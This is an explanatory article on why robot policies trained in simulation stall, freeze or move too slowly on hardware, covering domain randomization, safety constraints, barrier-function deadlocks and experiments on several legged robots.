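# Over-cautious robots: stalling, refusal and slow motion when simulation-trained policies move to hardware

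## What over-caution looks like on a physical robot

An over-cautious robot stalls, refuses to approach or moves slowly when the real risk doesn't require it. This is a familiar problem with robots that are trained in simulation and then moved to hardware. A crash that is harmless in simulation can injure somebody in the physical world, so developers train the robots to be cautious. Some of these robots then stop short of a gap they could pass through, hold the gripper away from the object they should pick up, or move so slowly that the trial ends before they finish the task.

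### Training in simulation and the reality gap

The robot learns a *policy*, a rule that turns its observations into actions. If the observations are camera images and a verbal instruction, roboticists call the policy a *vision-language-action model*. In reinforcement learning, the policy starts with more or less random actions, a numerical reward scores the results, and the training algorithm shifts the policy toward the actions that scored well.

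He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Agile But Safe*, trained a policy this way for the Unitree Go1, a 12 kg four-legged robot, to run to a goal among obstacles. At each step the policy takes in the joint positions, the foot contacts, the direction of the goal and the distance to the nearest surface along each of 11 rays, and outputs target angles for 12 joints. The simulator then computes the resulting motion for 1,280 copies of the robot at once. The policy earns reward for reaching the goal and for running fast, and loses reward for collisions. It loses a smaller amount when the robot stands still far from the goal while facing away from it, a penalty added to discourage waiting. After training, they ran the policy on the physical robot with no further training, which roboticists call *zero-shot transfer*.

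The difficulty is the *reality gap*, the differences between simulation and the physical robot and its surroundings. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, finds such differences in the physics, sensors, motors and overall system design. Most simulators leave out the battery, so they miss the drop in voltage under load that reduces the motors' torque. Real motors also respond with a delay that simulated motors lack. A policy can also learn to depend on the simulator's errors, because behavior that works only in flawed physics still earns reward during training.

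If the simulated floor has more grip than the laboratory floor, a robot that stops 10 cm short of the wall in simulation may slide into it on hardware. A developer who cannot measure the grip exactly will want the robot to brake earlier everywhere. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that a policy that keeps its expected collisions within a limit in simulation can exceed that limit on the real robot, and that the possible excess grows with the mismatch between the two. The remedy is to require more safety in simulation than the robot would need if the simulator were accurate. If the simulator was in fact nearly accurate, the real robot will be more cautious than it needs to be.

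Developers also add caution by hand. Aljalbout and colleagues list lower speeds and gentler maneuvers among the common ways to get a policy to transfer, since a slow robot is less sensitive to delays, sensor noise and errors in the simulated physics. Caution that comes from training is harder to see than this deliberate slowness, because nobody chose a speed.

### Where trained caution comes from

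*Domain randomization* means varying the simulator's physics or sensing during training so that the policy can handle a range of conditions. For the Go1, He and colleagues drew the friction factor from a range of 0.4 to 1.1, changed the body's mass by up to 1.5 kg either way, and added noise to the joint readings and measured distances. One policy has to work in all of these conditions, and a gait that is safe on the most slippery floor may be slower than a floor with good grip requires.

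*System identification* reduces uncertainty about the real robot: the developer measures the robot and fits the simulator's parameters to it. Randomization instead trains the policy to cope with that uncertainty. Neither method replaces the other. In *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) point out that a simulator remains an approximation even after very accurate measurement, and they describe successful walking robots whose developers identified the parameters first and randomized afterwards.

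Practitioners have come to worry about randomizing too much. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, teaches graduate students that randomization involves a tradeoff between robustness and precision. Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, a position paper from the humanoid maker Apptronik and the University of Texas at Austin, write that excessive randomization makes policies conservative and that developers have largely dropped it in favor of careful system identification. They base the claim about conservatism on earlier work on a two-legged robot and did not measure it themselves. Their account of current practice may also fit large humanoids better than the rest of the field, since Aljalbout and colleagues still count randomization among the most popular methods. *ZEST* (2026), a project that transfers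 athletic skills to robots zero-shot, kept randomization but varied the masses only slightly, on the ground that too much variability can make policies "overly conservative or aggressive", so excessive caution is only one of the possible effects.

A *safety constraint*, by contrast, is a limit on expected cost, such as collisions, that the policy must respect while it maximizes reward. A simpler alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each collision, but the policy may then accept some collisions if the speed it gains is worth more. Under a constraint, extra reward cannot justify exceeding the limit. *SPiDR*, by As and colleagues, is stricter still. It runs several versions of the simulator side by side and adds extra cost wherever their predictions of what will happen next differ. The paper acknowledges that the policy may therefore avoid places that would earn high reward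 and are safe in reality, because the simulator is unsure about them.

The remaining source is a *safety filter*, a layer outside the policy that predicts danger and changes or blocks the policy's action in response. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) breaks the usual design into a monitor that rates the current risk, a fallback policy that keeps the robot safe, and a mechanism that decides when the fallback takes over. Some filters replace the risky action outright, while others correct it until it counts as safe. He and colleagues gave their Go1 a filter that replaces the action. A learned network estimates whether the running policy is heading for a failure and, if so, hands control to a recovery policy.

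A safety filter is over-cautious when it blocks actions that would have done no harm. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, describe one way this happens. Their filters assess a planned move from a compressed summary of the robot's camera image. Two scenes might differ only in where a block stands, so that the same push is dangerous in one and harmless in the other. If the summary has lost the block's position, the filter must treat both pushes the same way, and a filter set to let almost no accidents through will block both. Mootz and colleagues tested this only in simulation, but the reasoning applies to any filter whose inputs leave out information relevant to safety.

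A developer diagnosing a hesitant robot can switch off a filter and watch what the robot does without it. Randomization and constraints shape the policy before it reaches the hardware, so undoing their effects requires retraining.

### Stalling, keeping away and running out of time

The simplest form of over-caution is the stall. Suppose a walking robot's goal lies straight behind a row of boxes. Its controller commands it forward, a safety filter cancels the part of the command that would bring it into the boxes, and eventually none of the command is left. The robot stands still, although it could safely walk around the end of the row. *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025), which tested a safety filter on four-legged and humanoid robots, describes such "deadlocks" as a limitation of every filter that does not look ahead. It gives the usual remedy, a navigation layer that steers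 the robot away from places where it would get stuck. Roboticists use the term *freezing* when a robot stops, or nearly stops, although a safe way to continue exists. The best-known case is the "freezing robot problem", in which a robot halts in a crowd of pedestrians.

In other cases, the robot keeps moving but does not approach or touch its target. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports this in two tasks, grabbing an object and wiping a surface. The robot's main controller follows a fixed plan, so it keeps commanding the same path, while the safety filter keeps pushing the arm back from an obstacle on that path. The robot jitters in front of the obstacle and never finishes the task.

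An undertrained robot can look over-cautious because it, too, may stop short of touching an object. During a ten-minute unattended session in *Practice Is Not Free* (2026), a robot arm twice hovered 1 to 2 cm above a cube without descending far enough to grasp it. The arm had learned from human demonstrations, and nothing in its training discouraged contact. An earlier policy in the same project approached without grasping after 20,000 training steps, but completed the task unaided after 60,000.

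The last form is slow motion, which can lead to a *timeout*, a trial that reaches its time limit with neither success nor a safety violation. In simulation, He and colleagues trained a version of their running policy under a safety constraint and with half the usual reward for speed. It averaged 1.12 m/s in its successful runs, and 43.5% of all its runs timed out. Goals in training were up to 7.5 m ahead, and episodes lasted seven to nine seconds. At 1.12 m/s, the robot needs 6.7 seconds to reach the farthest goal in a straight line, which leaves little time to go around obstacles. The timeout rate also includes runs in which the robot stalls, and some of these timeouts were probably stalls, since He and colleagues report that their policies get stuck where obstacles are close together.

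### Safety margin or transfer failure

A slow robot may be doing exactly what it should. Caution that lowers the rate of real harm enough to justify the task performance it costs is a *safety margin*, and a developer who trains it away will get collisions in return. The same slowness may instead be a *transfer failure*, a loss of performance that appears only on hardware because simulation and reality differ. The central question about any over-cautious robot is which of these it shows, and the figure that papers most often report, the share of trials that succeed, cannot settle it. Aljalbout and colleagues make the general complaint that a success rate does not reveal where or why a transfer failed. The simulated runs of He and colleagues show how much it can hide:

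| Policy | Success | Collision | Timeout | Average speed when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
| No constraint, half the speed reward | 83.2% | 15.5% | 1.3% | 2.04 m/s |
| Safety constraint | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 m/s |
| Safety constraint, half the speed reward | 49.1% | 7.4% | 43.5% | 1.12 m/s |

The plain policy and the constrained one have the same success rate, but the plain policy crashes in more than a fifth of its runs, while the constrained one usually fails by running out of time. Which is better depends on how much harm a collision would do, which is different for a robot among cardboard boxes than for one among children.

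The other two rows are easier to judge. Halving the speed reward of the unconstrained policy made it slower, but on average it also crashed less and succeeded more. Doing the same to the constrained policy prevented fewer than two collisions per hundred runs and lowered its success rate from 77% to 49%. That trade-off would probably be acceptable in few jobs. The averages come from only three training runs each, and the constrained policy's timeout rate varied widely between them, so the small differences deserve little weight, but the drop in its success rate is large enough to take seriously.

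These numbers all describe caution in simulation. On the physical Go1, the constrained policy again collided less than the unconstrained one and again ran more slowly. It had learned this caution in simulation and kept it on the robot, so by the definition above this is not a transfer failure. The usual measure of transfer would also miss it. Aljalbout and colleagues define the *performance gap* as the difference between a policy's results in simulation and its results on the robot, so a policy that is equally slow in both has a gap of zero. Such caution can still be excessive. If the developers randomized over floors that the robot will never meet, the slowness does not make the robot safer, and the fault lies in what they asked for in simulation rather than in the transfer.

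Hesitation can also appear on hardware alone. When He and colleagues trained a policy without random false distance readings, the real robot sometimes trembled near a wall, having met only round pillars in training. Including the false readings had prepared the policy for unfamiliar shapes. This added randomization made the robot less hesitant, so a developer who had heard only that randomization makes robots cautious would have reduced it when the robot needed more.

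Robots also stall on hardware for reasons unrelated to caution. Many real robots slow to a stop as a protective measure when messages between their computers go missing, and simulations almost never include this routine. Muratore and colleagues describe a simpler case, in which a policy can learn motor commands too weak to move the real robot because simulators tend to underestimate friction. Loosening a safety constraint would not fix this. Telling these cases apart requires tests on the hardware that compare the harm caution prevents with the tasks it leaves undone.

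## Why theory predicts slow or inactive policies

Whether a trained policy runs, creeps or stands still depends on how the developer defined the score that training increases. The score can be the average reward over many randomized simulators, the reward in the worst simulator of a set, or the reward subject to a limit on expected cost. Each can produce a slow robot for a different reason, and one small example shows all three.

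A robot runs down a corridor where an obstacle always appears 2 m ahead, so it must be able to stop within 2 m. Friction limits how hard it can brake, so its top safe speed is √(2 × friction coefficient × 9.81 × 2). That is 5.6 m/s on a floor with a coefficient of 0.8 and 3.4 m/s at 0.3. The developer doesn't know the floor's friction, so the simulator draws the coefficient uniformly between 0.3 and 0.8. The policy cannot sense the friction and chooses only a speed, up to 5.6 m/s. It earns one point for each m/s of speed and loses a fixed number of points if it crashes.

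### Average reward over randomized simulators

Write ξ for the simulator's settings and J(π, ξ) for the expected reward of policy π under those settings. Domain randomization normally maximizes the average:

maximize over π: average over ξ of J(π, ξ)

In the corridor, the robot never crashes at 3.4 m/s or below. At a higher speed v, it crashes on every floor too slippery for that speed, and these floors make up a fraction (v²/39.24 − 0.3)/0.5 of the total. The score is v minus the product of the penalty and this fraction. Setting the slope of the score to zero gives a best speed of 9.81 divided by the penalty, as long as the result lies between 3.4 and 5.6 m/s.

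With a penalty of 2, the best speed is therefore 4.9 m/s, even though the robot crashes on 63% of the floors, because a crash counts only as much as losing 2 m/s of speed. With a penalty of about 2.9 or more, the best speed is 3.4 m/s and the robot doesn't crash.

This robot slows down only when randomized friction is combined with a crash penalty. With no penalty, it runs at 5.6 m/s however much the friction varies. If the friction is known to be 0.8, the robot can run at full speed without crashing, so the penalty doesn't slow it.

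Even then, more randomization can make the robot faster. If the developer widens the friction range to 0.1–0.8 and keeps the penalty at 3, the best speed rises from 3.4 to 4.6 m/s. Avoiding every crash would now mean running at 2.0 m/s, and because the floors are spread over a wider range, each extra m/s makes a smaller share of them unsafe. The best policy therefore accepts crashes on the slipperiest floors in order to run faster on the rest. The wider range slows the robot down only when the penalty is above about 4. This may partly explain the warning in *ZEST* that too much variability can make policies either conservative or aggressive.

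Lee gives the usual prediction that a policy trained across widely different dynamics may favor actions that are safe across the whole range, and so behave conservatively even on the robot the developer expected. Lee suggests identifying the important dynamics first and randomizing only around the remaining uncertainty. If measurements in the corridor narrow the friction to between 0.6 and 0.8, the best speed at a penalty of 3 rises from 3.4 to about 4.85 m/s, still without a crash, provided the measurements are accurate.

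### Worst-case reward over a set of simulators

A developer who cannot tolerate failure on any plausible floor may look only at the worst one in a set U:

maximize over π: minimum over ξ in U of J(π, ξ)

Probabilities no longer matter. In the corridor, the worst floor has a friction of 0.3, and the robot crashes there above 3.4 m/s. If it is going to crash anyway, its best speed is 5.6 m/s. The robot therefore chooses between scoring 3.4 and scoring 5.6 minus the crash penalty, and it slows down once the penalty exceeds about 2.2.

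| Crash penalty | Speed if friction is known to be 0.8 | Speed for best average | Speed for best worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 m/s | 5.6 m/s | 5.6 m/s |
| 2 | 5.6 m/s | 4.9 m/s | 5.6 m/s |
| 2.5 | 5.6 m/s | 3.9 m/s | 3.4 m/s |
| 3 | 5.6 m/s | 3.4 m/s | 3.4 m/s |

Worst-case training is far more sensitive to rare conditions than training on the average, though it is not always more cautious, as the row for a penalty of 2 shows. With a penalty of 5, adding a floor with a friction of 0.1 that turns up once in a thousand runs hardly changes the average, so the robot trained on the average still runs at 3.4 m/s. Under the worst-case objective, it slows to 2.0 m/s. If the set includes a floor with no grip at all, a large enough penalty makes standing still the best choice. A robot in a crowd can freeze for much the same reason, when its predictions of where people will walk become so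 uncertain that they cover every path.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study a milder version in which an adversary may shift each sensor reading by a limited amount but does not change the physics. They maximize the ordinary reward and require only that the reward under the most harmful shifts stay above a chosen level. The developer can decide how much ordinary performance to give up for protection against the worst case.

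### Reward under a cost limit

A safety constraint separates the reward from the harm. Write J(π) for the expected reward, C(π) for the expected cost, such as the number of collisions, and d for the limit:

maximize over π: J(π), subject to C(π) ≤ d

Training algorithms often handle the limit with a *Lagrange multiplier* λ, a price per unit of cost that the algorithm adjusts as it goes:

maximize over π, minimize over λ ≥ 0: J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

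The algorithm alternates between improving the policy at the current penalty weight, λ, and updating λ. Andam and colleagues explain that λ tends to rise while the policy exceeds the limit and to fall while it stays below. They also observe that a penalty term with a fixed weight gives the same formula with λ held constant.

In the corridor, limiting crashes to 10% of the simulated floors gives a speed of 3.7 m/s, and the multiplier, which acts as the crash penalty, settles at about 2.65. Allowing no crashes gives 3.4 m/s. A developer who guessed a penalty of 2 would have got crashes on 63% of the floors, so the limit is easier to specify than the penalty. But the limit applies to the whole range of simulated floors, so on a real floor with a friction of 0.8 the robot still runs at 3.7 m/s, although 5.6 m/s would have been safe.

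### When standing still gets the best score

A robot that stands still usually earns no reward and causes no cost. In the formula above it scores λd. A policy that moves, with expected reward R and expected cost C, scores R − λC + λd. The term λd appears in both, so standing still is better whenever

R < λC

that is, whenever the expected task reward is below the multiplier times the expected cost. It is the optimal policy if this holds for every way of moving. Anything that raises the estimated cost makes the condition easier to meet, including the cost that As and colleagues add in *SPiDR* where their simulators disagree. A penalty for standing still, like the one He and colleagues gave their Go1, makes it harder to meet.

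Standing still is never optimal in the corridor, because the robot can run at 3.4 m/s without crashing, but a policy can still settle on it. Suppose that early in training, before the robot has learned to brake, it moves at 3 m/s and crashes in half its runs on every kind of floor, and the multiplier is 10. Moving then earns a reward of 3 and a penalty of 5, so the algorithm shifts the policy toward moving less. A robot that hardly moves gets no practice at braking, so it doesn't discover that it can run safely at 3.4 m/s.

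A motionless robot's cost is below any limit greater than zero, so the multiplier λ falls, and in this example moving becomes the better choice again once λ drops below 6. A fixed penalty cannot fall this way, and neither can λ when the limit is exactly zero, because the cost is never below zero.

### Caution in a simulated benchmark

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) tested this kind of training on six tasks built in the video game Doom. The agents are game characters that act on first-person images. The physics is simple and nothing was transferred to hardware, so the results are evidence about the training objectives, not about robots. In a task called Remedy Rush, the agent earns reward for collecting health items and incurs a cost for picking up harmful ones. In every task, the agent can earn reward without incurring any cost, so standing still is never the best policy.

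Some agents stood still anyway. When Tomilin and colleagues subtracted the cost from the reward with a fixed weight, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 cut the reward in Remedy Rush from 94.9 to 18.3, and a weight of 2 cut it to zero. The reward also fell to zero in a task about carrying weapons. In a task about climbing down into a cave, the agent kept a third of its reward at the highest weight, while its cost almost vanished. The cave has a staircase, which probably made it easier to find a safe way to earn reward.

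They also ran agents with a limit of zero, and both the agent with a fixed penalty and the agent with an adjustable multiplier mostly chose the action that does nothing. In these runs, a violation also ended the episode or erased the agent's progress, so the behavior cannot be attributed to the multiplier alone. The cave was again an exception, because the agent with the multiplier learned to climb down safely. It earned 194, compared with 38 for an agent that ignored costs and ended its episodes with its first leap.

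When limits were above zero, tightening them lowered the reward, in some tasks out of proportion to the change in the limit. One agent's training in Remedy Rush followed the course expected with an adjustable penalty. The agent first explored at random, then collected items recklessly, then became over-cautious and restricted its movements to get under the limit, and finally recovered a high reward while staying within it.

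At the hardest level of Remedy Rush, much of the reward that constrained agents missed was due to a failure to learn rather than to the safety limit. The best constrained method earned a reward of 14.3 at a safety cost of 4.2, while a human player earned 36.9 at the same cost. The human had more actions available and played only ten episodes, but the gap is wide. In a separate comparison, an agent that trained on the easier levels first earned 18.8, while one that spent the same number of steps on the hardest level earned 6.7. Both kept their cost below 5. A developer who loosens the limit on an over-cautious policy may therefore be treating the wrong problem, when a training schedule that starts with easier tasks would have made it faster at the same level of safety.

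### Deadlock in safety filters

A safety filter can immobilize a robot even when the policy always commands movement. The theory is most developed for filters based on a *control barrier function*. This is a function h of the robot's state that is positive where the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. It could be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the required clearance. At each step the filter finds the command closest to the controller's own that satisfies

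rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The robot may approach an obstacle quickly while it is far away, more slowly as it gets closer, and not at all once h reaches zero.

At some points on the edge of the safe region, the filter's correction exactly cancels the controller's command toward the goal. Control theorists call such a point an *undesired equilibrium*, and the walking robot stops behind its row of boxes because it has reached one.

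Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) gave the original analysis in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*. Their controller solves a single optimization that strictly requires safety but can relax progress toward the goal. A function V measures how far the robot still has to go, like height in a landscape whose lowest point is the goal. For a robot that can move freely in any direction, the unwanted rest points lie on the obstacle's boundary, where the steepest directions of V and the barrier function h line up.

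Whether the robot gets stuck there depends on what a small sideways push does. In an example from Reis and colleagues, the obstacle is a circle of radius 1.5 centered 3 units from the goal, and the rest point is on its far side. If V were equally steep in all directions, a push would grow and the robot would slide around the circle. They made V six times as steep sideways as along the line to the goal, so the controller corrects the push and brings the robot back to the rest point. For this circle, the robot gets stuck when that ratio is above three. A simulated robot that started well clear of the obstacle also failed to reach the goal.

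Their condition compares the curvature of the landscape with that of the obstacle. A flat surface, such as the row of boxes, has no curvature, so a robot facing one gets stuck even when the landscape is equally steep in all directions.

Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) analyzed the more common arrangement, in which the filter corrects a separate controller, in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*. The filter adds rest points only on the edge of the safe region, and these points are the same for every choice of h and α that describes that region. Making the filter brake earlier or later therefore changes how the robot approaches the obstacle, but not where it can get stuck. Mestres and colleagues also found that for robots moving in a plane around a bounded obstacle, the number of these points is always odd, so there is at least one.

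When a robot has to go around an obstacle, the best available result is a single unstable rest point, meaning one that the robot slips away from, according to Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*. Robots that start on the left pass on the left, those on the right pass on the right, and somewhere between them is a start from which the robot does neither. Sensor noise will usually nudge a real robot off such a point, so lasting stalls come from stable rest points. Reis and Aguiar (2024) add, in *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework*, that these stable points can lie very close to danger. Designers may therefore have to choose highly conservative safety margins, which slow the robot elsewhere too.

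Several remedies change the controller or the filter. Reis and colleagues rotated the landscape near the obstacle so that the two directions never line up. In *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, Tan and Dimarogonas (2021) modified the optimization to remove every unwanted rest point inside the safe region and one type on its boundary. Chen and colleagues tuned the controller and the filter together, which in simulation removed stable rest points while keeping the robot safe. None of these remedies works for every obstacle. Mestres and colleagues constructed a non-convex obstacle, one whose outline bends inward somewhere, for which stable rest points remain under any controller that would otherwise reach the goal, so a robot facing such an obstacle still needs a navigation layer.

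Another approach is to build the task into the filter. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot has to jump a 25 cm gap while its controller only commands it to walk forward. In simulation, a filter designed only to prevent unsafe states rarely let it complete the jump. Such a filter does not favor the far side over the near one. A filter that also kept the robot in states from which it could still cross and land safely succeeded significantly more often over 1,000 episodes, and the physical Go2 also made the jump with it.

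### Inferring the physics from recent motion

The corridor robot was slow because it had to use one speed for all floors. With the friction as an input, it could run at each floor's safe limit, which averages 4.6 m/s over the range with no crashes, a third faster than 3.4 m/s. A policy can get some of this benefit without that input, because the robot's recent commands and the motion that followed carry information about the floor. A policy that uses this history can adjust its speed. It can still be trained on the average over simulators, so averaging does not by itself force a policy to act for the worst case.

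*PrivilegedDreamer* (Byrd, Crandell and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on five simulated tasks, each with a hidden quantity such as friction, mass or motor strength. A network with memory estimates the hidden quantity from past states and actions, and the policy receives the estimate as an input. The network learns to make these estimates in simulation, where the true value is available. The estimates came within 5% of the true value after a few steps, and the average reward was 41% higher than the next best method's.

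A 5% error would matter little in the corridor. A robot that overestimates the friction by 5% needs 2.1 m to stop instead of 2 m, and can make up for it by running about 2.5% slower. But the 41% figure overstates how much adaptation increased speed. In the one task where friction varied, which was to make a simulated walker run as fast as possible, the method scored 7% higher than the version without the estimator (766 against 716). The largest gains came in tasks where the goal depended on the hidden quantity, such as sorting objects by weight. Byrd and colleagues also write that randomization tends to make policies overly conservative, but their experiments don't test this because they measured reward, not caution.

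Adaptation also requires the robot to get the evidence before it reaches the danger. In a ball-throwing task where the policy had only a few steps to judge the ball's mass, a standard method with no estimator scored 946, against 789 for the method with one. Friction is particularly hard to estimate because a foot that pushes gently holds just as well on a slippery floor as on a good one, and the limit shows only when the robot pushes hard enough to slip. A policy that starts cautious may therefore never gather the evidence that it could go faster. Even a good estimate describes the floor the robot has just crossed, and the next patch may be wet. Some allowance for the worst case is still reasonable in these situations.

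Theory does not determine how much performance a real robot loses. The policy that runs at 3.4 m/s loses 39% of its attainable speed if the real floor has a friction of 0.8, and nothing if it has a friction of 0.3. The loss depends on where the real floor lies in the range, how close training came to the best policy, and whether any estimate of the physics still holds on hardware. Developers can measure it only by running the physical robot.

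## Experiments on how much randomization slows real robots

Robotics papers often state that too much domain randomization makes a policy overly conservative, usually in passing or with a citation. A direct test would train policies that differ only in how widely the simulator's physics vary, then time them all on the same task with the same robot. The result would not necessarily apply to every robot, because in the corridor example the loss depended on the crash penalty and on where the real floor lay in the range. Two published experiments come close to this test. One compared the top speeds of randomized and unrandomized policies, and the other roughly doubled the ranges and measured errors. Neither tried a series of widths or timed the robot on a task.

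### A slower trot on the Laikago

*Iterative Reinforcement Learning Based Design of Dynamic Locomotion Skills for Cassie* (2019) describes walking policies that worked on the real two-legged robot Cassie even though they were trained without randomized physics. The paper proposes that later research find out which design choices make transfer succeed, instead of always randomizing. It warns that randomization could make the final policy too conservative, but doesn't report a result showing this.

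Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, measured how much randomization slowed the Laikago, a four-legged robot from Unitree. Their policies learned to follow a rough sketch of a gait at a chosen speed. The randomization varied the robot's mass by up to 20%, its rotational inertia and the stiffness of its motors' position control by up to 50%, and the control delay from 0 to 20 ms. The robot trotted at up to 0.9 m/s with randomization and 1.1 m/s without it, both in simulation and on hardware.

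Randomization therefore cost 18% of the top speed. Like the caution of He and colleagues' constrained Go1, this loss was already present in simulation.

It is unclear whether the slower trot was also safer. On hardware, the unrandomized trotting policy kept its balance for more than ten seconds with 10 kg of extra load, and also with 16 ms of added delay. Xie and colleagues give no comparable figures for the slower policy. They also don't report how many runs they used to measure the two speeds, or how much the speeds varied.

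Their other comparisons suggest that randomization can protect a robot against problems it doesn't have. They trained simulated robots to pace, a gait in which both legs on one side move together, without measuring the body's velocity. The randomized policies tolerated 38 ms of delay, compared with 12 ms for the unrandomized ones, but they carried only 9 kg of extra mass instead of 18 kg and withstood a sideways push of only 13 N instead of 22 N. The real Laikago's delay is under 4 ms, so the unrandomized policies already had more tolerance than they needed. On hardware, neither kind of pacing policy could control the robot's sideways speed, and the robot often fell over. Adding random pushes to the training didn't fix this, since the policies still lacked a velocity measurement.

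Randomizing only the delay gave a better result. A policy trained with delays of up to 20 ms worked with a 32 ms delay in simulation and on the robot, while policies trained without randomization failed above about 17 ms. Xie and colleagues don't report how fast this policy moved. They advise developers to use simulation to identify which quantities cause failures, and to randomize only those. A developer with a slow robot could then stop randomizing the unnecessary quantities before narrowing the ranges of the ones that matter.

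### Doubling the ranges on a Go2

*Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (Sobanbabu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared two widths of randomization in hardware tests on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a four-legged Unitree Go2 carrying a 4.7 kg weight. The normal ranges varied the mass of the robot's base by up to 20% and its center of mass by up to 10 cm in each direction. The wide ranges allowed 40% and 20 cm, and let the rotational inertia rise much further. The normal-range and wide-range policies used the same underlying robot model.

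They also trained policies on an improved model obtained by system identification. They recorded the real robot's movements and cut the recordings into short clips. They then simulated each clip with many candidate values for the mass, center of mass, inertia and motor strength, and kept the values that best reproduced the real motion. Next, they calculated which commands would best reduce the remaining uncertainty, recorded the robot carrying them out, and refined the estimates. They still used the normal randomization ranges when training these policies.

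The table gives the errors on the real robots, relative to the policy with normal ranges and no identification. Lower is better.

| Task | Normal ranges | Wide ranges | Identified, first stage | Identified, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, forward jump | 1.00 | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Go2, turning jump | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Go2, following speed commands | 1.00 | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
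| Go2, tilting the body on command | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| G1, following speed commands | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.87 | Not tested |

Widening the ranges clearly worsened the two jumps but made little difference to following speed commands. It reduced body-tilt error by 15%. Perhaps the wider inertia range suited a robot with a heavy load, although the experiment didn't isolate this.

These errors measure caution only indirectly. For the forward jump, Sobanbabu and colleagues added together the robot's sideways drift and how far it missed its target distance of 0.85 m and target height of 0.35 m. A jump that falls short increases this error, but so does one that goes too far. In the speed tests, walking too slowly or too quickly also increases the error. The experiment is therefore good evidence that wide randomization can reduce precision, the tradeoff that Lee teaches, but weaker evidence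 that it makes robots hesitate.

Much of the gain from identification may come from representing the motors correctly, which wider variation in the robot's mass cannot achieve. The identified models included motors whose torque levels off near its limit, reducing the available torque there by 20–26%, while the other policies trained with motors that always delivered the commanded torque. In a separate comparison of motor models, accounting for this loss of torque cut the error in the forward jump by 45%.

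### The source behind the Apptronik claim

Morgenstein and colleagues cite only one work for their claim about conservatism, Li, Peng and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024). It is an odd source for the claim, because it used very wide randomization and reported fast, agile movement on a real Cassie robot.

The simulator used to train Cassie's policies varied the ground's friction coefficient from 0.3 to 3.0, the mass of each body part by up to 50%, and the communication delay from 0 to 25 ms. The mass range is wider than the wide range used for the Go2. With policies trained this way, Cassie ran 400 m in 2 minutes 34 seconds, averaging 2.6 m/s, and jumped 1.4 m forward from standing. A walking policy followed speed commands with an average error of about 0.1 m/s, and did so again 492 days later without retuning, despite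 wear on the robot.

The policy receives the last two seconds of its own commands and sensor readings, so it can adjust to the robot it is controlling. This may be why it could still run and jump after training on such wide randomization ranges. Cassie averaged 1.14 m/s when told to walk at 1.4 m/s, and 0.5 m/s when told to walk backward at 1 m/s. Narrower ranges might have made it faster, but without a second policy trained on them, there is no way to tell whether randomization caused the shortfall.

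Li and colleagues' hardware comparisons addressed different questions. One set compared ways of building the policy by having Cassie step in place and measuring how much it drifted and tilted. Another compared policies trained on one task with policies trained on many. A Cassie trained only to stand fell over when someone pushed it far enough forward, even if its training had included random pushes. One trained to walk as well as stand took a few steps and recovered. Li and colleagues therefore recommend varying the tasks as well as the physics to make policies more robust.

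Li and colleagues say that the randomization ranges can't be arbitrarily large because the robot may then fail to learn any useful skill, and they cite another paper on the limits of adding more randomization. A policy that has failed to learn may look hesitant, but that is a different problem from excessive caution in a competent policy. They also mention overly conservative behavior when discussing rewards for smooth movement, which they kept small early in training so that the robot would not become too timid to learn the skill.

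Their experience with random pushes offers some support for the general worry. Frequent pushes during training made normal walking worse, and long pushes kept the robot from learning to run well. The robot learned no useful jump when jumping training included pushes, so they left pushes out of that training.

Training with pushes could also make the robot both slower and safer. In simulation, Li and colleagues moved the center of mass of every body part 8 cm backward, beyond anything in training. A policy trained on forward walking alone fell, while the same kind of policy trained with pushes kept walking forward at reduced speed. The slower walk was a useful response to the shifted mass, but a developer who measured only speed would have counted it as a loss.

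Morgenstein and colleagues also claim that developers have largely moved to system identification, but they offer no survey or count. They argue that an accurate simulator can itself hold back learning in a large humanoid. They calculate that if every dimension of a robot doubles, its joints need about 16 times the stiffness to hold it up, while its motors deliver only about eight times the torque. The random movements at the start of training then hit the torque limits sooner, and the policy learns less from them. For their humanoid, Apollo, they first trained a policy in an idealized simulator without joint friction, delay or torque limits. They then used an accurate simulator to train a second policy to imitate the first policy's movements, and ran the second policy on the robot. The case study doesn't compare different amounts of randomization.

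### Correcting the simulator

If randomization is a response to an inaccurate simulator, a more accurate one should reduce the need for it. *Achieving Precise and Reliable Locomotion with Differentiable Simulation-Based System Identification* (Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues, 2025) tested how correcting only the simulated motors would affect a small two-legged robot called Mini π. The researchers removed a motor from the robot, mounted it on a table with a rod as its load, and recorded how it followed a varied series of commands.

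They then simulated the same commands in a *differentiable simulator*, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the result. They used these calculations to adjust the motor's friction, damping and rotor inertia until the simulated movement matched the recording as closely as possible. On new commands, the squared error was about one-eighth of the error with the uncorrected simulated motor, which had no friction or damping.

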